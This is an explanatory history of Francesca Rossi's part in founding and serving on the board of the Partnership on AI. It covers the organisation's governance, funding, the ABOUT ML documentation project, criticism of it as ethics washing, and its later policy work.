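# Francesca Rossi's role in founding and governing the Partnership on AI

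## The founding of the Partnership on AI and Rossi's part in it, 2015 to January 2017

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a nonprofit organisation in which companies, academics, civil society groups and media organisations together write voluntary guidance on artificial intelligence. Amazon, Facebook, Google with its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced it in September 2016. Apple joined in January 2017, and PAI counts it as a founder too. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, represented the company at the launch and sat on PAI's board until her term ended in 2025.

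PAI follows a model called multistakeholder governance, in which companies, researchers, civil society and sometimes governments take part in a body that makes rules or guidance. This model sits somewhere between ordinary regulation, in which a legislature or agency writes the rules and can punish whoever breaks them, and self-regulation, in which an industry writes its own. It differs from self-regulation only if people from outside the industry have a real say. At its launch, PAI consisted only of companies. The Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions* dates the organisation's expansion into a multistakeholder body to 2017, when six not-for-profit members joined the board.

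Rossi received her doctorate at Pisa in 1993 and became a full professor of computer science at the University of Padova in 2001. She worked on constraint programming, a way of solving problems by stating the conditions a solution must meet, and on how to combine the preferences of several agents into one decision. Her January 2016 CV, in FBK's *Francesca Rossi* (2016), lists about 170 articles and the presidency of the board of trustees of IJCAI, a major international AI conference. She spent 2014–15 as a fellow of Harvard's Radcliffe Institute and joined IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center in October 2015, on leave from Padova. By then she was also on the scientific advisory board of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

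She traces her interest in ethics to her year at Radcliffe. In an interview for Carnegie Council's *Can You Code Gut Feeling?* (2022), she recalled being the only computer scientist among about 50 fellows, who had no interest in her latest theorem and asked instead what AI would do to the way people live and work. She said she chose IBM because a company, unlike a university, would let her influence how people use the technology in practice. She was recalling this seven years later, when her job was AI ethics, but her 2016 CV supports her account. One of the two current projects it lists extends her earlier work on collective decision-making to safety constraints and ethical principles. FLI funded the project with $275,000 for 2015 to 2018. She told Il Sole 24 Ore's *History of AI OECD* (2020) that when she joined FLI's outside advisers in 2015, researchers were only beginning to ask whether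 AI raised ethical problems at all.

### The talks before the launch

Research scientists at the five companies had been talking for about a year before the announcement, according to eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* (2016), and informal discussion of a joint nonprofit began at some point in 2016. The scientists' talks would therefore have started around the autumn of 2015, when Rossi arrived at IBM. She could have taken part from the outset, but whether she did is hard to establish because eWeek named none of the scientists in those early conversations.

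The most detailed account from the time is The New York Times' *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared about four weeks before the launch and drew on four people who were helping to create the group but were not authorised to speak publicly. The group had no name yet. A memorandum circulating among the companies set out a tentative plan to go public in mid-September, and DeepMind had asked to participate separately from its parent. The organisers modelled the group on the Global Network Initiative, in which companies and nongovernmental organisations work on free expression and privacy. The newspaper reported that people in the industry worried regulators would impose rules on AI, and that the companies wanted a framework for a self-policing organisation. It named Eric Horvitz, a senior researcher at Microsoft, as a participant and quoted David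 Kenny, general manager of IBM's Watson division, who said that government had a role but that policies often lag behind technologies. The article does not mention Rossi. An angry response on mathbabe, *Tech industry self-regulates AI ethics in secret meetings* (2016), objected that the secrecy of the talks kept the public from seeing how unnamed insiders weighed benefit against harm.

Apple was also involved, though it stayed out of the announcement. A company spokeswoman told TechNewsWorld that Tom Gruber and other Apple staff had worked with the founders before the launch, and that Apple had contributed to the memorandum of understanding and the organisation's tenets (*Apple Formally Joins High-Powered AI Partnership*).

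First-hand accounts of the talks contain little detail. Horvitz said in his launch statement for the Partnership on AI that he was pleased with how "early discussions among colleagues blossomed" into a long-term collaboration. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (2016) that DeepMind was proud to have worked with the other companies to form it. Neither said who proposed what. In the Carnegie Council interview, Rossi mentioned Radcliffe, then FLI, then "all the other initiatives that started", but did not describe the negotiations.

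### The launch and its promises

The companies announced the Partnership on AI (in full, the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society) on 28 September 2016 at IBM's Watson headquarters in New York. Rossi represented IBM, Horvitz Microsoft, Yann LeCun Facebook, and Suleyman Google and DeepMind. Ralf Herbrich, Amazon's director of machine learning, was missing from the group photograph. *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (Conn, 2016) also lists Greg Corrado of Google among the leaders. Horvitz and Suleyman were to co-chair the organisation "in the interim", until it had a full board and an executive director, according to MediaPost's *Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft Announce AI Partnership*.

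In the joint press release, which appears in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), the companies said members would conduct research, recommend best practices and publish research under an open licence. The subjects would include fairness, transparency, privacy, collaboration between people and AI systems, and the technology's reliability. Each founding company would contribute money and research resources, and corporate and non-corporate members would have equal representation on the board. The partnership did not intend to lobby governments, which eWeek reported with the qualification "for the moment at least". The companies also published eight tenets of responsible development on the new website, according to McGill University's *Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM join forces to set guidelines* (2016).

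Horvitz told Xconomy that the organisation would be "fiercely independent" (*Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*). The five founding companies had pledged to fund it for several years but did not disclose the sum. Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, reported a plan for a ten-seat board, with one seat for each company and the rest for people from academia and nonprofits. Because the companies were providing the funding, the organisation's independence at the start depended mostly on this promised division of seats.

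The press release included a two-sentence statement from Rossi, whom it identified as "AI Ethics Researcher, IBM Research". She first cited the "tremendous advances" of the past five years in AI and "cognitive computing", a term IBM used heavily to sell Watson, and named healthcare, financial services and commerce among the industries they were changing. She then said the partnership would give consumer and industrial users of such systems "a vital voice in the advancement of the defining technology of this century" and foster collaboration between people and machines that was "both trustworthy and beneficial".

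The outsiders Rossi mentioned in that statement were users of the technology, and the industrial users were the kind of customer IBM had. Horvitz's statement included more groups, welcoming colleagues in ethics, law and policy, as well as the public. Rossi mentioned neither academics nor campaigners and did not comment on how the board would work. Two sentences of press copy are weak evidence of what she thought, and she has since made a much fuller case for multistakeholder work.

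The journalist Parloff thought the partnership was aimed at least partly at defusing public concern about AI. Greg Hager, an academic computer scientist and past chair of the Computing Community Consortium, which promotes long-range computing research, pointed out that industry supplied only about 10% of research funding in the field. That share had barely changed in more than a decade, while technology companies had grown to make up half of the top ten companies by market value. Hager (2016), in *World’s Largest Technology Companies Create Historic Partnership on AI*, expected PAI to bring researchers new resources and a clear agenda. However, he wrote with contributions from Horvitz, so his was not an outsider's view. The praise that Conn collected for FLI's website was not fully independent either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who found it encouraging that industry was taking the initiative,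 sat on FLI's scientific advisory board with Rossi, and PAI had asked people in the field for their comments.

### The first board

On 27 January 2017, PAI announced Apple's membership and named its first board, which it then called the board of trustees. The full statement is in MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group*.

| Company members | Independent members |
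|---|---|
| Greg Corrado (Google/DeepMind) | Dario Amodei (OpenAI) |
| Tom Gruber (Apple) | Jason Furman (Peterson Institute for International Economics) |
| Ralf Herbrich (Amazon) | Subbarao Kambhampati (Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and Arizona State University) |
| Eric Horvitz (Microsoft) | Deirdre Mulligan (University of California, Berkeley) |
| Yann LeCun (Facebook) | Carol Rose (American Civil Liberties Union) |
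| Francesca Rossi (IBM) | Eric Sears (MacArthur Foundation) |

The board had grown from the ten planned seats to twelve, because Apple's arrival added a company seat and the promise of parity required a matching non-company seat. All twelve members had equal votes, so neither half could outvote the other. The board would set the organisation's direction and oversee its general activities. It would also appoint an executive director to run the organisation day to day. An executive steering committee would commission and evaluate work within the scope set by the board. The trustees were to meet for the first time on 3 February in San Francisco.

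Within four months, the companies had kept their promise of equal seats. "Independent" meant only that a member did not work for a founding company. Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was then at OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory that built its own AI systems. Kambhampati came from AAAI, the AI researchers' association. Horvitz was a past president of AAAI, and Rossi had been elected a councillor there in 2013. Mulligan, Rose, Furman and Sears were less closely connected to the industry's laboratories. PAI did not say in its announcement who had picked the six, but presumably the companies did, since they were its only members at that point.

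Horvitz was on the twelve-member board that PAI announced, but Suleyman, the other interim co-chair, was not. Corrado took the seat that Google and DeepMind shared, although Parloff had reported in September that it would go to someone from DeepMind.

### What "founder" means in Rossi's case

People used the term "founding members" loosely from the first day. It refers to the companies that would contribute money and research resources in the text of the press release, but to Horvitz, Rossi, LeCun, Suleyman and the absent Herbrich in the caption to the launch photograph, which was taken for IBM.

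PAI has since given several accounts of its origin. Its answers to common questions credit a group of AI researchers representing six companies. Elsewhere on its old website, PAI describes a founding coalition of companies, civil society organisations and academic institutions, which is hard to reconcile with a launch at which only companies were members. Its tenth-anniversary timeline, *Progress Through Partnership*, attributes the founding to five companies and quotes Suleyman and Corrado, but does not mention Rossi.

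The narrower descriptions of Rossi's role are the best supported. An earlier Partnership on AI (PAI) profile says that, as a board member, she "represents IBM as one of the founding partners", which most naturally means that IBM was the founding partner. The World Economic Forum's *Francesca Rossi* calls her "a founding member of the board", and the January 2017 announcement confirms this. PAI went much further when it gave her an award in 2025, calling her "one of the visionary founders" in *Partnering for Impact* (2025). This was a tribute, and PAI included no account of what she did in 2015 or 2016. Rossi herself said more modestly that she felt fortunate to have been part of PAI "since its start".

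If anyone has a special claim to be called a founder, it is Horvitz and Suleyman, who were the interim co-chairs and signed the organisation's introductory letter as "Founding Co-Chairs". In that letter, *Partnership on AI*, they wrote "We designed the Partnership on AI" and described a structure meant to ensure "balanced governance by diverse stakeholders". Rossi was one of the other company representatives, on the same footing as LeCun and Herbrich.

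IBM separately claims, in its corporate profile *Francesca Rossi*, that she "spearheaded IBM's efforts as a founding member" of PAI. There is little evidence for this from outside the company. Conn listed her among the partnership's leaders the day after the launch, but was writing for an institute that Rossi advised. Xconomy also called her a founding member, but in a description of the launch photograph that closely follows IBM's caption. IBM did choose her to speak for it in the press release and then gave her its seat on the board. A company would be unlikely to do both for someone with a minor part in the project, so the claim is plausible. Still, IBM mentions no meeting that she called or document that she drafted, whereas Apple could at least point to the memorandum and the tenets. Kenny spoke for IBM in the press during the negotiations, and an executive of his rank, rather than a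 researcher less than a year into her job, probably committed the company's money.

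## The board and its first critics, 2017 to 2020

The founders' promise of equal seats for companies and nonprofits became a rule in PAI's bylaws, according to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. Each founding company appoints one board member for a limited term, and the seat that Google and DeepMind share is supposed to rotate every year.

Early on, Jerremy Holland replaced Tom Gruber in Apple's board seat, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced Yann LeCun in Facebook's. PAI announced both changes in *PAI Announces New Institutional Board Directors*, which gave no term length or limit on renewals. IBM kept Rossi in its seat throughout these years.

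### What a director can and cannot do

The board sets PAI's direction, appoints its executive director, and decides on every application to become a partner (PAI's word for a member). Directors also have the usual duty to look after a nonprofit's money and legal standing. They do not decide what a particular project finds or recommends. PAI explains that directors could otherwise dictate results, including results that would hurt the founding companies' profits.

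The restriction applies to both halves of the board. As directors, Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) could not toughen a report on criminal justice, and Rossi could not soften one about a product that IBM sold.

Terah Lyons, who had worked on AI policy in the Obama White House, became executive director in October 2017 and was PAI's first employee. PAI employed 38 people in 2020, according to the Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2023). Staff draft guidance with people from partner organisations, but no partner has to follow it, including founding companies with board seats. Lyons hoped that organisations would feel compelled to follow standards they had helped to set, which she called "a measure of accountability" in a 2019 VentureBeat interview, *Partnership on AI's Terah Lyons talks ethics washing, moonshots, and power*. She also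 said that companies could not veto work for making them look bad.

ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* summarises PAI's tax returns, including the directors listed for each year. The directors are grouped below by employer.

| Year | Company directors | Other directors | Revenue | Expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 6 | 6 | $7.5 million | $0.8 million |
| 2018 | 6 | 3 | $10.2 million | $3.0 million |
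| 2019 | 5 | 4 | $6.1 million | $7.2 million |
| 2020 | 6 | 5 | $7.7 million | $8.5 million |

On these lists, company directors and outside directors were equal in number only in 2017. Dario Amodei, Subbarao Kambhampati and Deirdre Mulligan had left by the 2018 list, and nobody from outside the companies had replaced them. The lists are not fully reliable, since Rose is on those for 2018 and 2020 but missing from the one in between. Still, some nonprofit seats seem to have been empty until Angela Glover Blackwell of PolicyLink, a nonprofit, and the academic Ayanna Howard joined in 2019. If so, the company directors could have outvoted the others for a time, whatever the bylaws required.

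PAI counted all ten of its voting directors as "independent" in its 2020 return. On that form, the term concerns a director's own pay from PAI and dealings with it, so an employee of a company that funds PAI can qualify.

Rossi is on every list, unpaid and never as an officer of the board. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was chair in all four years, and Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation was vice chair. Of the six company directors PAI named in January 2017, only Horvitz and Rossi appear every year through 2020. Her long service probably gave her some influence on the board, but this is hard to check because no board minutes or votes appear to be public, including any on strategy, hiring Lyons or membership applications.

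### Who pays

Other for-profit partners add to the founders' initial grants with an annual contribution, which the Partnership on AI (PAI) has also called membership dues. PAI treats its main corporate funding as general support that a company cannot reserve for a particular project. This makes it harder for a company to buy a particular finding, but a company unhappy with PAI's work could still stop giving.

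PAI raised far more than it spent in its first two years. By the end of 2018 it had net assets of $13.9 million, more than four times that year's expenses. It then ran deficits in 2019 and 2020. A reserve of this size would have let it survive the loss of any one donor for a while, which is some protection for the staff's independence.

The rest of the money comes from foundations. An earlier list from the Partnership on AI includes Luminate, MacArthur, Pivotal Ventures, Ford, Knight and Sloan. MacArthur has given $2.6 million since 2017, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Leveraging Diversity to Advance Beneficial AI*, so with Sears as vice chair, the nonprofit half of the board also included a funder. ProPublica's yearly totals do not separate corporate money from foundation money. The most recent accounts, in the Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026), show that companies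 supplied 53% of revenue and philanthropy 47%.

### Rossi and the documentation project

Rossi's most specific recorded work at PAI in these years was helping to start ABOUT ML, a project on documenting machine learning systems. People who buy or use such a system often do not know what data its developers trained it on, what they built it for or where it fails. Documentation gives them this information in a standard form, like a nutrition label on food.

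IBM researchers had already made a proposal of their own in *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018). They borrowed the idea of a supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer describes a product's origins and the tests it has passed. Many industries use these declarations even where no law requires them. A company providing an AI service would fill in a FactSheet covering the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and provenance, and customers could examine it. The paper includes a list of items for a FactSheet and completed examples for two fictitious services. Kush Varshney was one of the 13 authors, but Rossi was not.

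Researchers at Microsoft and Google had published rival documentation formats, such as datasheets for datasets and model cards. Some templates fitted on a page, while others ran to more than ten pages of prose and graphs. *ABOUT ML* (Raji and Yang, 2019) pointed out that every team documenting a system had to work out for itself which questions mattered. Raji and Yang, both at PAI, wanted to condense the competing proposals into common guidelines and templates.

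PAI credits several people with the idea. According to its *ABOUT ML Origin Story*, Hanna Wallach of Microsoft and Margaret Mitchell of Google suggested that PAI take on the work they and their colleagues had begun. Rossi and Varshney "also approached PAI" with the idea of working on documentation, and contributed to the early and later efforts. Horvitz saw the need to bring the formats together in one programme. PAI wrote this account in retrospect, as much to thank contributors as to record the history. But it describes a specific step that Rossi took, and no such description can be found of her part in the founding. Elsewhere, PAI describes Wallach, Mitchell and four others as "instrumental" and lists Rossi, Varshney and Horvitz after them as key contributors.

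IBM had an interest in the matter because a shared industry norm might have followed its FactSheets format. Its influence on the first draft is visible in the Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML v0 Appendix* (2021), which reproduces FactSheets questions such as "What is the intended use of the service output?" However, PAI presented them as part of an incomplete list from several academic papers and invited the public to suggest more.

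Rossi also spoke about the project in public, on a panel about documentation at PAI's third All Partners Meeting, which drew more than 200 people to London in late September 2019. Sears moderated, and the other panellists were Wallach, Mitchell, Deborah Raji of PAI and Lassana Magassa of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab. The Partnership on AI's *Co-Creating the Future of Responsible AI* gives their names but not what they said.

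PAI had announced ABOUT ML by 1 May 2019 and planned a first draft for July, according to AIhub's *The Partnership on AI launches initiative to enhance machine learning transparency* (2019). The procedure followed the way engineers write internet standards:

1. PAI publishes a draft and collects comments from the public.
2. Staff revise the draft, and a steering committee of 30 people from partner organisations approves it by "rough consensus", which does not require everyone to agree.
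3. For major releases, the Tech Policy Lab convenes panels of people whom the technology affects but whom developers rarely consult, and PAI makes final edits in response.

Raji and Yang added the panels because earlier work had left out civil rights organisations, governments and the people companies use these systems on. They promised recommendations rather than "a rigid list of requirements", and acknowledged that transparency has limits as a way of earning trust.

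A later list of the project's advisers has 35 names, 15 of whom worked for companies. Two of these were from IBM, including Rachel Bellamy, a FactSheets author, and another was Holland, Apple's director on PAI's board. Directors do not decide the outcome of projects, but they could evidently advise on one or, like Rossi, propose one. The board and the projects were therefore less separate in practice than PAI's governance page suggests.

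Raji and Yang expected a more formal version at the beginning of 2020, but PAI's stated goal for 2021 was still to design pilots that it could test. By the end of 2020 the project had produced a draft and a broad discussion. It is much less clear whether the project had changed how any company documents its systems.

### The charge of ethics washing

Critics accuse a company of ethics washing when they think it uses ethics bodies or principles to look responsible and avoid binding rules. In April 2019, the researcher Ben Wagner described it in HeraldNet's *Real or artificial?* as using ethics "as a tool to reach an end, like avoiding regulation". He was commenting on Google, which had just dropped a new AI ethics council, not on PAI.

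Outsiders can rarely establish a company's motives, so it makes more sense to compare its actions with its claims. The charge against PAI would be stronger if companies weakened findings that threatened their business, or cited their membership while changing nothing, and weaker if a founding company followed PAI guidance that went against its own interests.

When VentureBeat raised this criticism with Lyons in 2019, she agreed that people might see PAI as "a fig leaf for industry", but said that its work challenged the industry's biases and that AI researchers, not the companies' communications departments, had created it. Her account of its origins fits Rossi, Horvitz and LeCun, who were all established scientists. Her answer is weaker than it sounds, though, because a company can benefit from its researchers' good intentions without sharing them.

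Rodrigo Ochigame made the fullest case against PAI in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”*, published in The Intercept in December 2019. Ochigame had worked at the MIT Media Lab, a PAI member, under its director Joichi Ito. The article distinguishes three possible policies towards a technology: no legal regulation, moderate rules that require technical adjustments, and restrictive rules that curb or ban its use. Companies can accept voluntary principles and moderate rules, and Ochigame argued that talk of "ethical AI" helped them avoid restrictive ones. One example was IBM, which released a bias-detection tool in September 2018, the same month the press revealed its secret work with the New York police on facial recognition.

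Ochigame's main evidence about PAI concerned a Californian bill to end cash bail and expand courts' use of algorithms that score the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. In November 2018, PAI's staff asked academic members to contribute to a joint statement on the bill. Ochigame and three colleagues objected that the algorithms learn from records of arrests and convictions, which are a poor guide to how people behave, and that no technical fix would make them fair. In their view, the draft treated bias as a problem that better data could solve. One of the four wrote in an internal email that no nonprofit had "any power in PAI". They urged Ito to withdraw the Media Lab from the partnership. He kept it in but complained privately to a hedge fund manager that "they water down stuff we try to say".

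The email's claim about power was formally wrong, since the ACLU's Rose sat on the board and had the same vote as any company director. But she had no authority over a project's conclusions, which were what mattered in this case.

PAI did change the text, noting in the final version that many experts thought courts could never justly detain people on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame called this a "meek concession". VentureBeat, by contrast, described the analysis PAI published in April 2019 as a warning that the tools were not ready to replace cash bail and a call to suspend their use. If VentureBeat is right, PAI went well beyond technical advice, and the story of a watered-down statement is incomplete. Ochigame was also a party to the dispute and had volunteered for a group campaigning against jail expansion, though the article discloses that connection and quotes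 emails at length.

Ochigame's better point was that none of the big companies in PAI sold pretrial risk tools, so the founders lost nothing by opposing them. Facial recognition was a harder test, because Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon all worked in that market.

### Access Now's resignation

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, joined PAI in 2019. It said in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that it wanted to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms", and warned that ethics was not enough without binding safeguards. Its staff member Fanny Hidvegi sat on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, as did Rossi, according to her Partnership on AI profile. PAI's rules would have required the board, on which Rossi sat, to approve Access Now's application.

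Access Now resigned from PAI on 13 October 2020, writing to its leadership that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" there. It had not found that PAI changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also disagreed with PAI about the purpose of the work. Access Now wanted human rights impact assessments and firm limits on use, including an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance. It concluded that PAI's publications could never match these positions because the partners' views were too far apart.

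PAI could have answered the complaint about its influence with examples, but no amount of evidence would have settled the disagreement over a ban. PAI had more than 100 members by then, over half of them nonprofits, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of*. The ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had led or supported bans on facial recognition, while Amazon and Microsoft were among the technology's best-known vendors. A body that seeks agreement among all of these organizations is unlikely to recommend a ban, even if most of its members want one. PAI had published an educational resource on facial recognition that year but took no position on whether anyone should use the technology.

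Replying for PAI, Lyons told VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes a long time and that PAI had been running programmes for only two years. She said corporate members were already making some "incremental choices" differently because of their engagement. On facial recognition, she said PAI decided case by case where it could have the most effect and was not always best placed to take a stance.

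Lyons's request for patience was reasonable for an organisation of that age, but her examples were weak. She named Facebook and Microsoft, which had taken part in a deepfake detection contest that PAI oversaw. Joining a research contest is a much smaller step than changing a product or giving up a sale. She also mentioned work on fairness and transparency but declined to name the companies involved, so nobody could check the claim. Amazon and Microsoft had suspended sales of facial recognition to US police in June 2020, during that summer's mass protests, but Lyons did not credit PAI with the decision.

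Neither Ochigame nor Access Now mentioned Rossi, and neither did PAI in its replies. The criticism applies to her because she was one of the directors who approved the strategy, but no public evidence shows whether she defended PAI's silence on facial recognition or argued against it.

VentureBeat pointed out that PAI had also not addressed AI's role in concentrating power in technology companies. A week before the resignation, a US House subcommittee had concluded that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, all founders of PAI, were monopolies. Lyons said that PAI had produced no research on the subject, although it had started an initiative on sharing AI's economic gains more widely. The founders' interests could explain such gaps, but so could a small staff that needed broad agreement. PAI could have made the cause easier to identify by publishing who had contributed to its policy papers,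 but it rarely did.

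## The mission in the years of generative AI and the end of Rossi's term, 2021 to 2026

Rebecca Finlay became PAI's chief executive in October 2021, a year after Access Now resigned. The guidance PAI published that year was still mostly general. According to PAI's tenth-anniversary timeline, the guidance covered documentation of machine learning systems, norms for publishing research, fairness in algorithmic decisions, and the treatment of data enrichment workers, who label and clean the data that developers train models on.

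Google DeepMind adopted PAI's recommendations on data enrichment in 2022, and Meta cited PAI's publication norms when it released OPT-175B, a large language model. These are PAI's own examples, but they are better than the ones Terah Lyons gave in 2020 because each links a company to a specific document. The DeepMind example is stronger, since a company can cite a norm without changing its practices.

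PAI also ran the ABOUT ML pilots, which it was still designing in 2021. It used them to examine how three organisations practised transparency: the UN's humanitarian coordination office, the financial software company Intuit, and Biologit. None of PAI's founding companies was among the three, including IBM, although Rossi had helped to start ABOUT ML.

### Guidance for particular technologies

From 2023, the Partnership on AI's best-known guidance dealt with particular kinds of AI. The first example was Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media, a framework for everyone who develops, creates or shares images, audio or video that AI generates or alters. Including all of them makes sense, because a developer's label on an AI-generated video is of little use if the platform that distributes the video removes it.

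Ten organisations supported the framework at its launch, and the Partnership on AI (PAI) announced in July 2023 that Google had joined. Supporters then wrote case studies on how they had applied it. By PAI's count, 16 organisations had done so by 2024, including Adobe, the BBC, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. Google and two civil society organisations, Meedan and Code for Africa, wrote the final round, and PAI based its overall analysis in 2025 on 18 supporters.

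These case studies are the best evidence of compliance for any of PAI's guidance. In 2020 Lyons had declined to name the companies that were changing their practices, but now large companies were describing their own conduct in public. But the supporters wrote the case studies themselves and could choose a case that suited them. A good account of one decision is also weak evidence of how a company handles the millions of other items on its platform.

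The Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment, also from 2023, is for a narrower group, the companies that provide foundation models. These are large models, such as the ones behind chatbots, that people can adapt to many uses. PAI asks the companies to develop and release them responsibly and to adjust as the models' capabilities and uses change. In July 2023, PAI had called on these companies to work out safeguards with civil society and academics.

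PAI's timeline gives the number of supporters for the synthetic media framework but not for this guidance. The nearest thing to a compliance check is a 2025 progress report, which examined how providers document a model's effects after releasing it and where they run into difficulty. The US standards agency NIST cited the report. But documentation is only one part of deploying a model safely, and some providers are not PAI partners. The partners in PAI's 2025 annual report include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Anthropic, whose co-founder Dario Amodei sat on PAI's first board.

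In 2025 PAI turned to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, and published three reports on them. One is a framework for deciding when developers should prioritize real-time failure detection, which means catching an agent's mistakes as it works, before they do harm. Checking afterwards may be enough for an agent that drafts a memo, but not for one that transfers money. Another deals with global governance. The third, posted on 30 September 2025, is a research agenda for policymakers and researchers. PAI introduced it by saying that the evidence to guide policy on agents did not exist yet.

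A research agenda has no signatories, so there is no compliance to measure. PAI published the agent reports earlier in the technology's development than most of its guidance, and governments were a larger part of the intended audience.

### From "does not intend to lobby" to a policy department

In 2016 the founders announced that PAI did "not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies" (Fortune, 2016). PAI never stayed out of public decisions entirely. Besides its work on pretrial risk scores, it argued in 2020 that the US authorities should not use PATTERN, a tool for assessing prisoners' risk, during the COVID-19 pandemic. But it had no department for such work until Stephanie Ifayemi founded one in 2022, according to the AI Standards Hub. PAI said when it appointed her that she came from the British government, where she had led work on AI standards.

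PAI dates its entry into "the policy sphere" to 2023. That year, its partners met in New York for a first Policy Forum, which led to a Policy Steering Committee, and PAI took part in discussions at Bletchley Park, where Britain held its AI Safety Summit. In 2024, several US agencies, including NIST and the Departments of Labor and State, cited its work. The 2025 posts listed on Partnership on AI's *Our Blog* include a critique of the US government's AI Action Plan and a response to an EU consultation on its planned strategy for applying AI.

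PAI also contributed to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It was one of many contributors, so its influence on the final text is hard to isolate. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they are meeting their obligations under the AI Act, which is binding. Unlike PAI's own guidance, the code is tied to duties that a regulator can enforce.

By July 2026 the Partnership on AI (2026) said it worked closely with governments and multilateral institutions "to inform public policy". Finlay co-led a session on safe and trustworthy AI at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance that month.

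Whether any of this is lobbying depends on the definition. For charities, US tax law defines lobbying narrowly, as trying to influence legislation. Advising a standards agency or helping to draft a code under an existing law generally falls outside that definition. The founders' wording also covered "other policymaking bodies", and by that standard PAI now does much of what they said it did not intend to do. They did not promise, however, that this intention would never change.

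The shift weakens one part of the ethics-washing charge, that PAI offers companies a substitute for law, because PAI helps to write a code that supports a law. But companies still supply about half of PAI's revenue, and some of them sell the models that these rules cover, so officials who read PAI's advice have good reason to ask who shaped it.

In October 2025 PAI launched the SAIGE Council, a standing group of outside researchers and experts who advise on the rigour and independence of its work. PAI had announced in December 2024 that it was starting a fund with Microsoft to support a "new AI expert group". If the council is that group, Microsoft, a founding company of PAI, helped to pay for the body that is supposed to keep PAI independent.

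### The end of Rossi's term

On 14 August 2025, the Partnership on AI announced that Rossi, Ben Coppin of Google DeepMind and William Covington of the University of Washington School of Law had completed their terms as directors. Three people joined the board: Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility; Christina Colclough, who founded The Why Not Lab and campaigns for workers' rights; and Roslyn Docktor, IBM's vice president for technology and science policy. Rossi had served for eight and a half years. PAI gave no reason for her departure other than the end of her term.

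In her last years as a director, Rossi chaired the audit committee, a formal responsibility she did not have in the early years. Partnership on AI's *Our Team* lists her as chair in a version from before the change. Such a committee normally oversees a nonprofit's accounts and its dealings with outside auditors. The post suggests that her colleagues trusted her with PAI's finances, but it would not have given her any special say over its guidance.

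The board on that list had 18 members, up from 12 in 2017. If OpenAI counts as a company, nine members came from companies and nine from elsewhere, in line with the rule of equal seats. In 2017, however, PAI had placed OpenAI's representative among the independent members. Intel and Capital One, which were not founders, also had directors. The founding companies therefore held a third of the seats, down from half, and IBM's single vote counted for less than it had when Rossi started.

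IBM chose Roslyn Docktor, who works in public policy, to take over its seat from Rossi, a computer scientist who came to ethics through research. Docktor runs IBM's policy agenda on AI, cloud computing, privacy, cybersecurity and quantum technology, and has testified before legislators. She joined the company in 2004, and the World Economic Forum's *Roslyn Docktor* describes her job as advancing IBM's "public policy and business objectives".

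Her experience suits an organisation that now advises governments, but it also weakens Lyons's old defence that PAI was the work of researchers rather than of corporate communications staff. A policy executive may be as sincere as a researcher, but part of her job is to influence rules on her employer's behalf. Not all the founders had made this change, since Apple and Meta still had heads of AI research on the board before Rossi left.

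It is unclear whether Docktor still holds the seat. In Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025*, published in March 2026, Finlay counted "two new board members", and the report names only Colclough and King as new. IBM remained on the list of partners. The report may have omitted Docktor by mistake, or she may have left the board within months of her appointment.

Rossi is a former director of the Partnership on AI (PAI), and "founding board director" is also accurate as a description of her past role. Biographies that still list her as a director are out of date, including a profile on PAI's old website that describes her as IBM's representative on the board. A biography for SNF Nostos 2026, a Stavros Niarchos Foundation event, correctly mentions her work with PAI without listing her as a board member.

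### The tributes of 2025

Jerremy Holland of Apple, then the board's chair, said in the August announcement that Rossi's "insights and vision" had been fundamental to shaping PAI's influence in the world. Finlay thanked all three departing directors for their time and expertise. Later that year PAI gave Rossi and Holland its ChangeMaker Award, which it had created in 2024 to honour people who had helped PAI and the wider field.

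PAI was honouring its sitting chair and a director who had just left. That is normal for a nonprofit, but it makes the award a thank-you from colleagues rather than an outside judgement of her work. PAI praised Rossi for her readiness to start research projects and expert groups. The only specific achievement it cited was her leadership of a 2025 panel on the future of AI research, which she led for AAAI, not PAI. It did not mention the audit committee or her part in ABOUT ML.

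In a warm statement for the occasion, Rossi called PAI's community "an AI ethics family" that united people with different experience, expertise and cultures. She said PAI had been "instrumental" in making AI development more responsible and had turned shared values into "meaningful and impactful progress". She gave no examples, though the synthetic media case studies and DeepMind's adoption of the data enrichment recommendations would have supported her claims to some extent.

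In July 2026, Finlay was more cautious about the field as a whole. She said it had principles but lacked "proof", meaning a verified and shared picture of good practice. Without that picture, Rossi's claim about progress is difficult to confirm or refute.

### The board and the tenth anniversary

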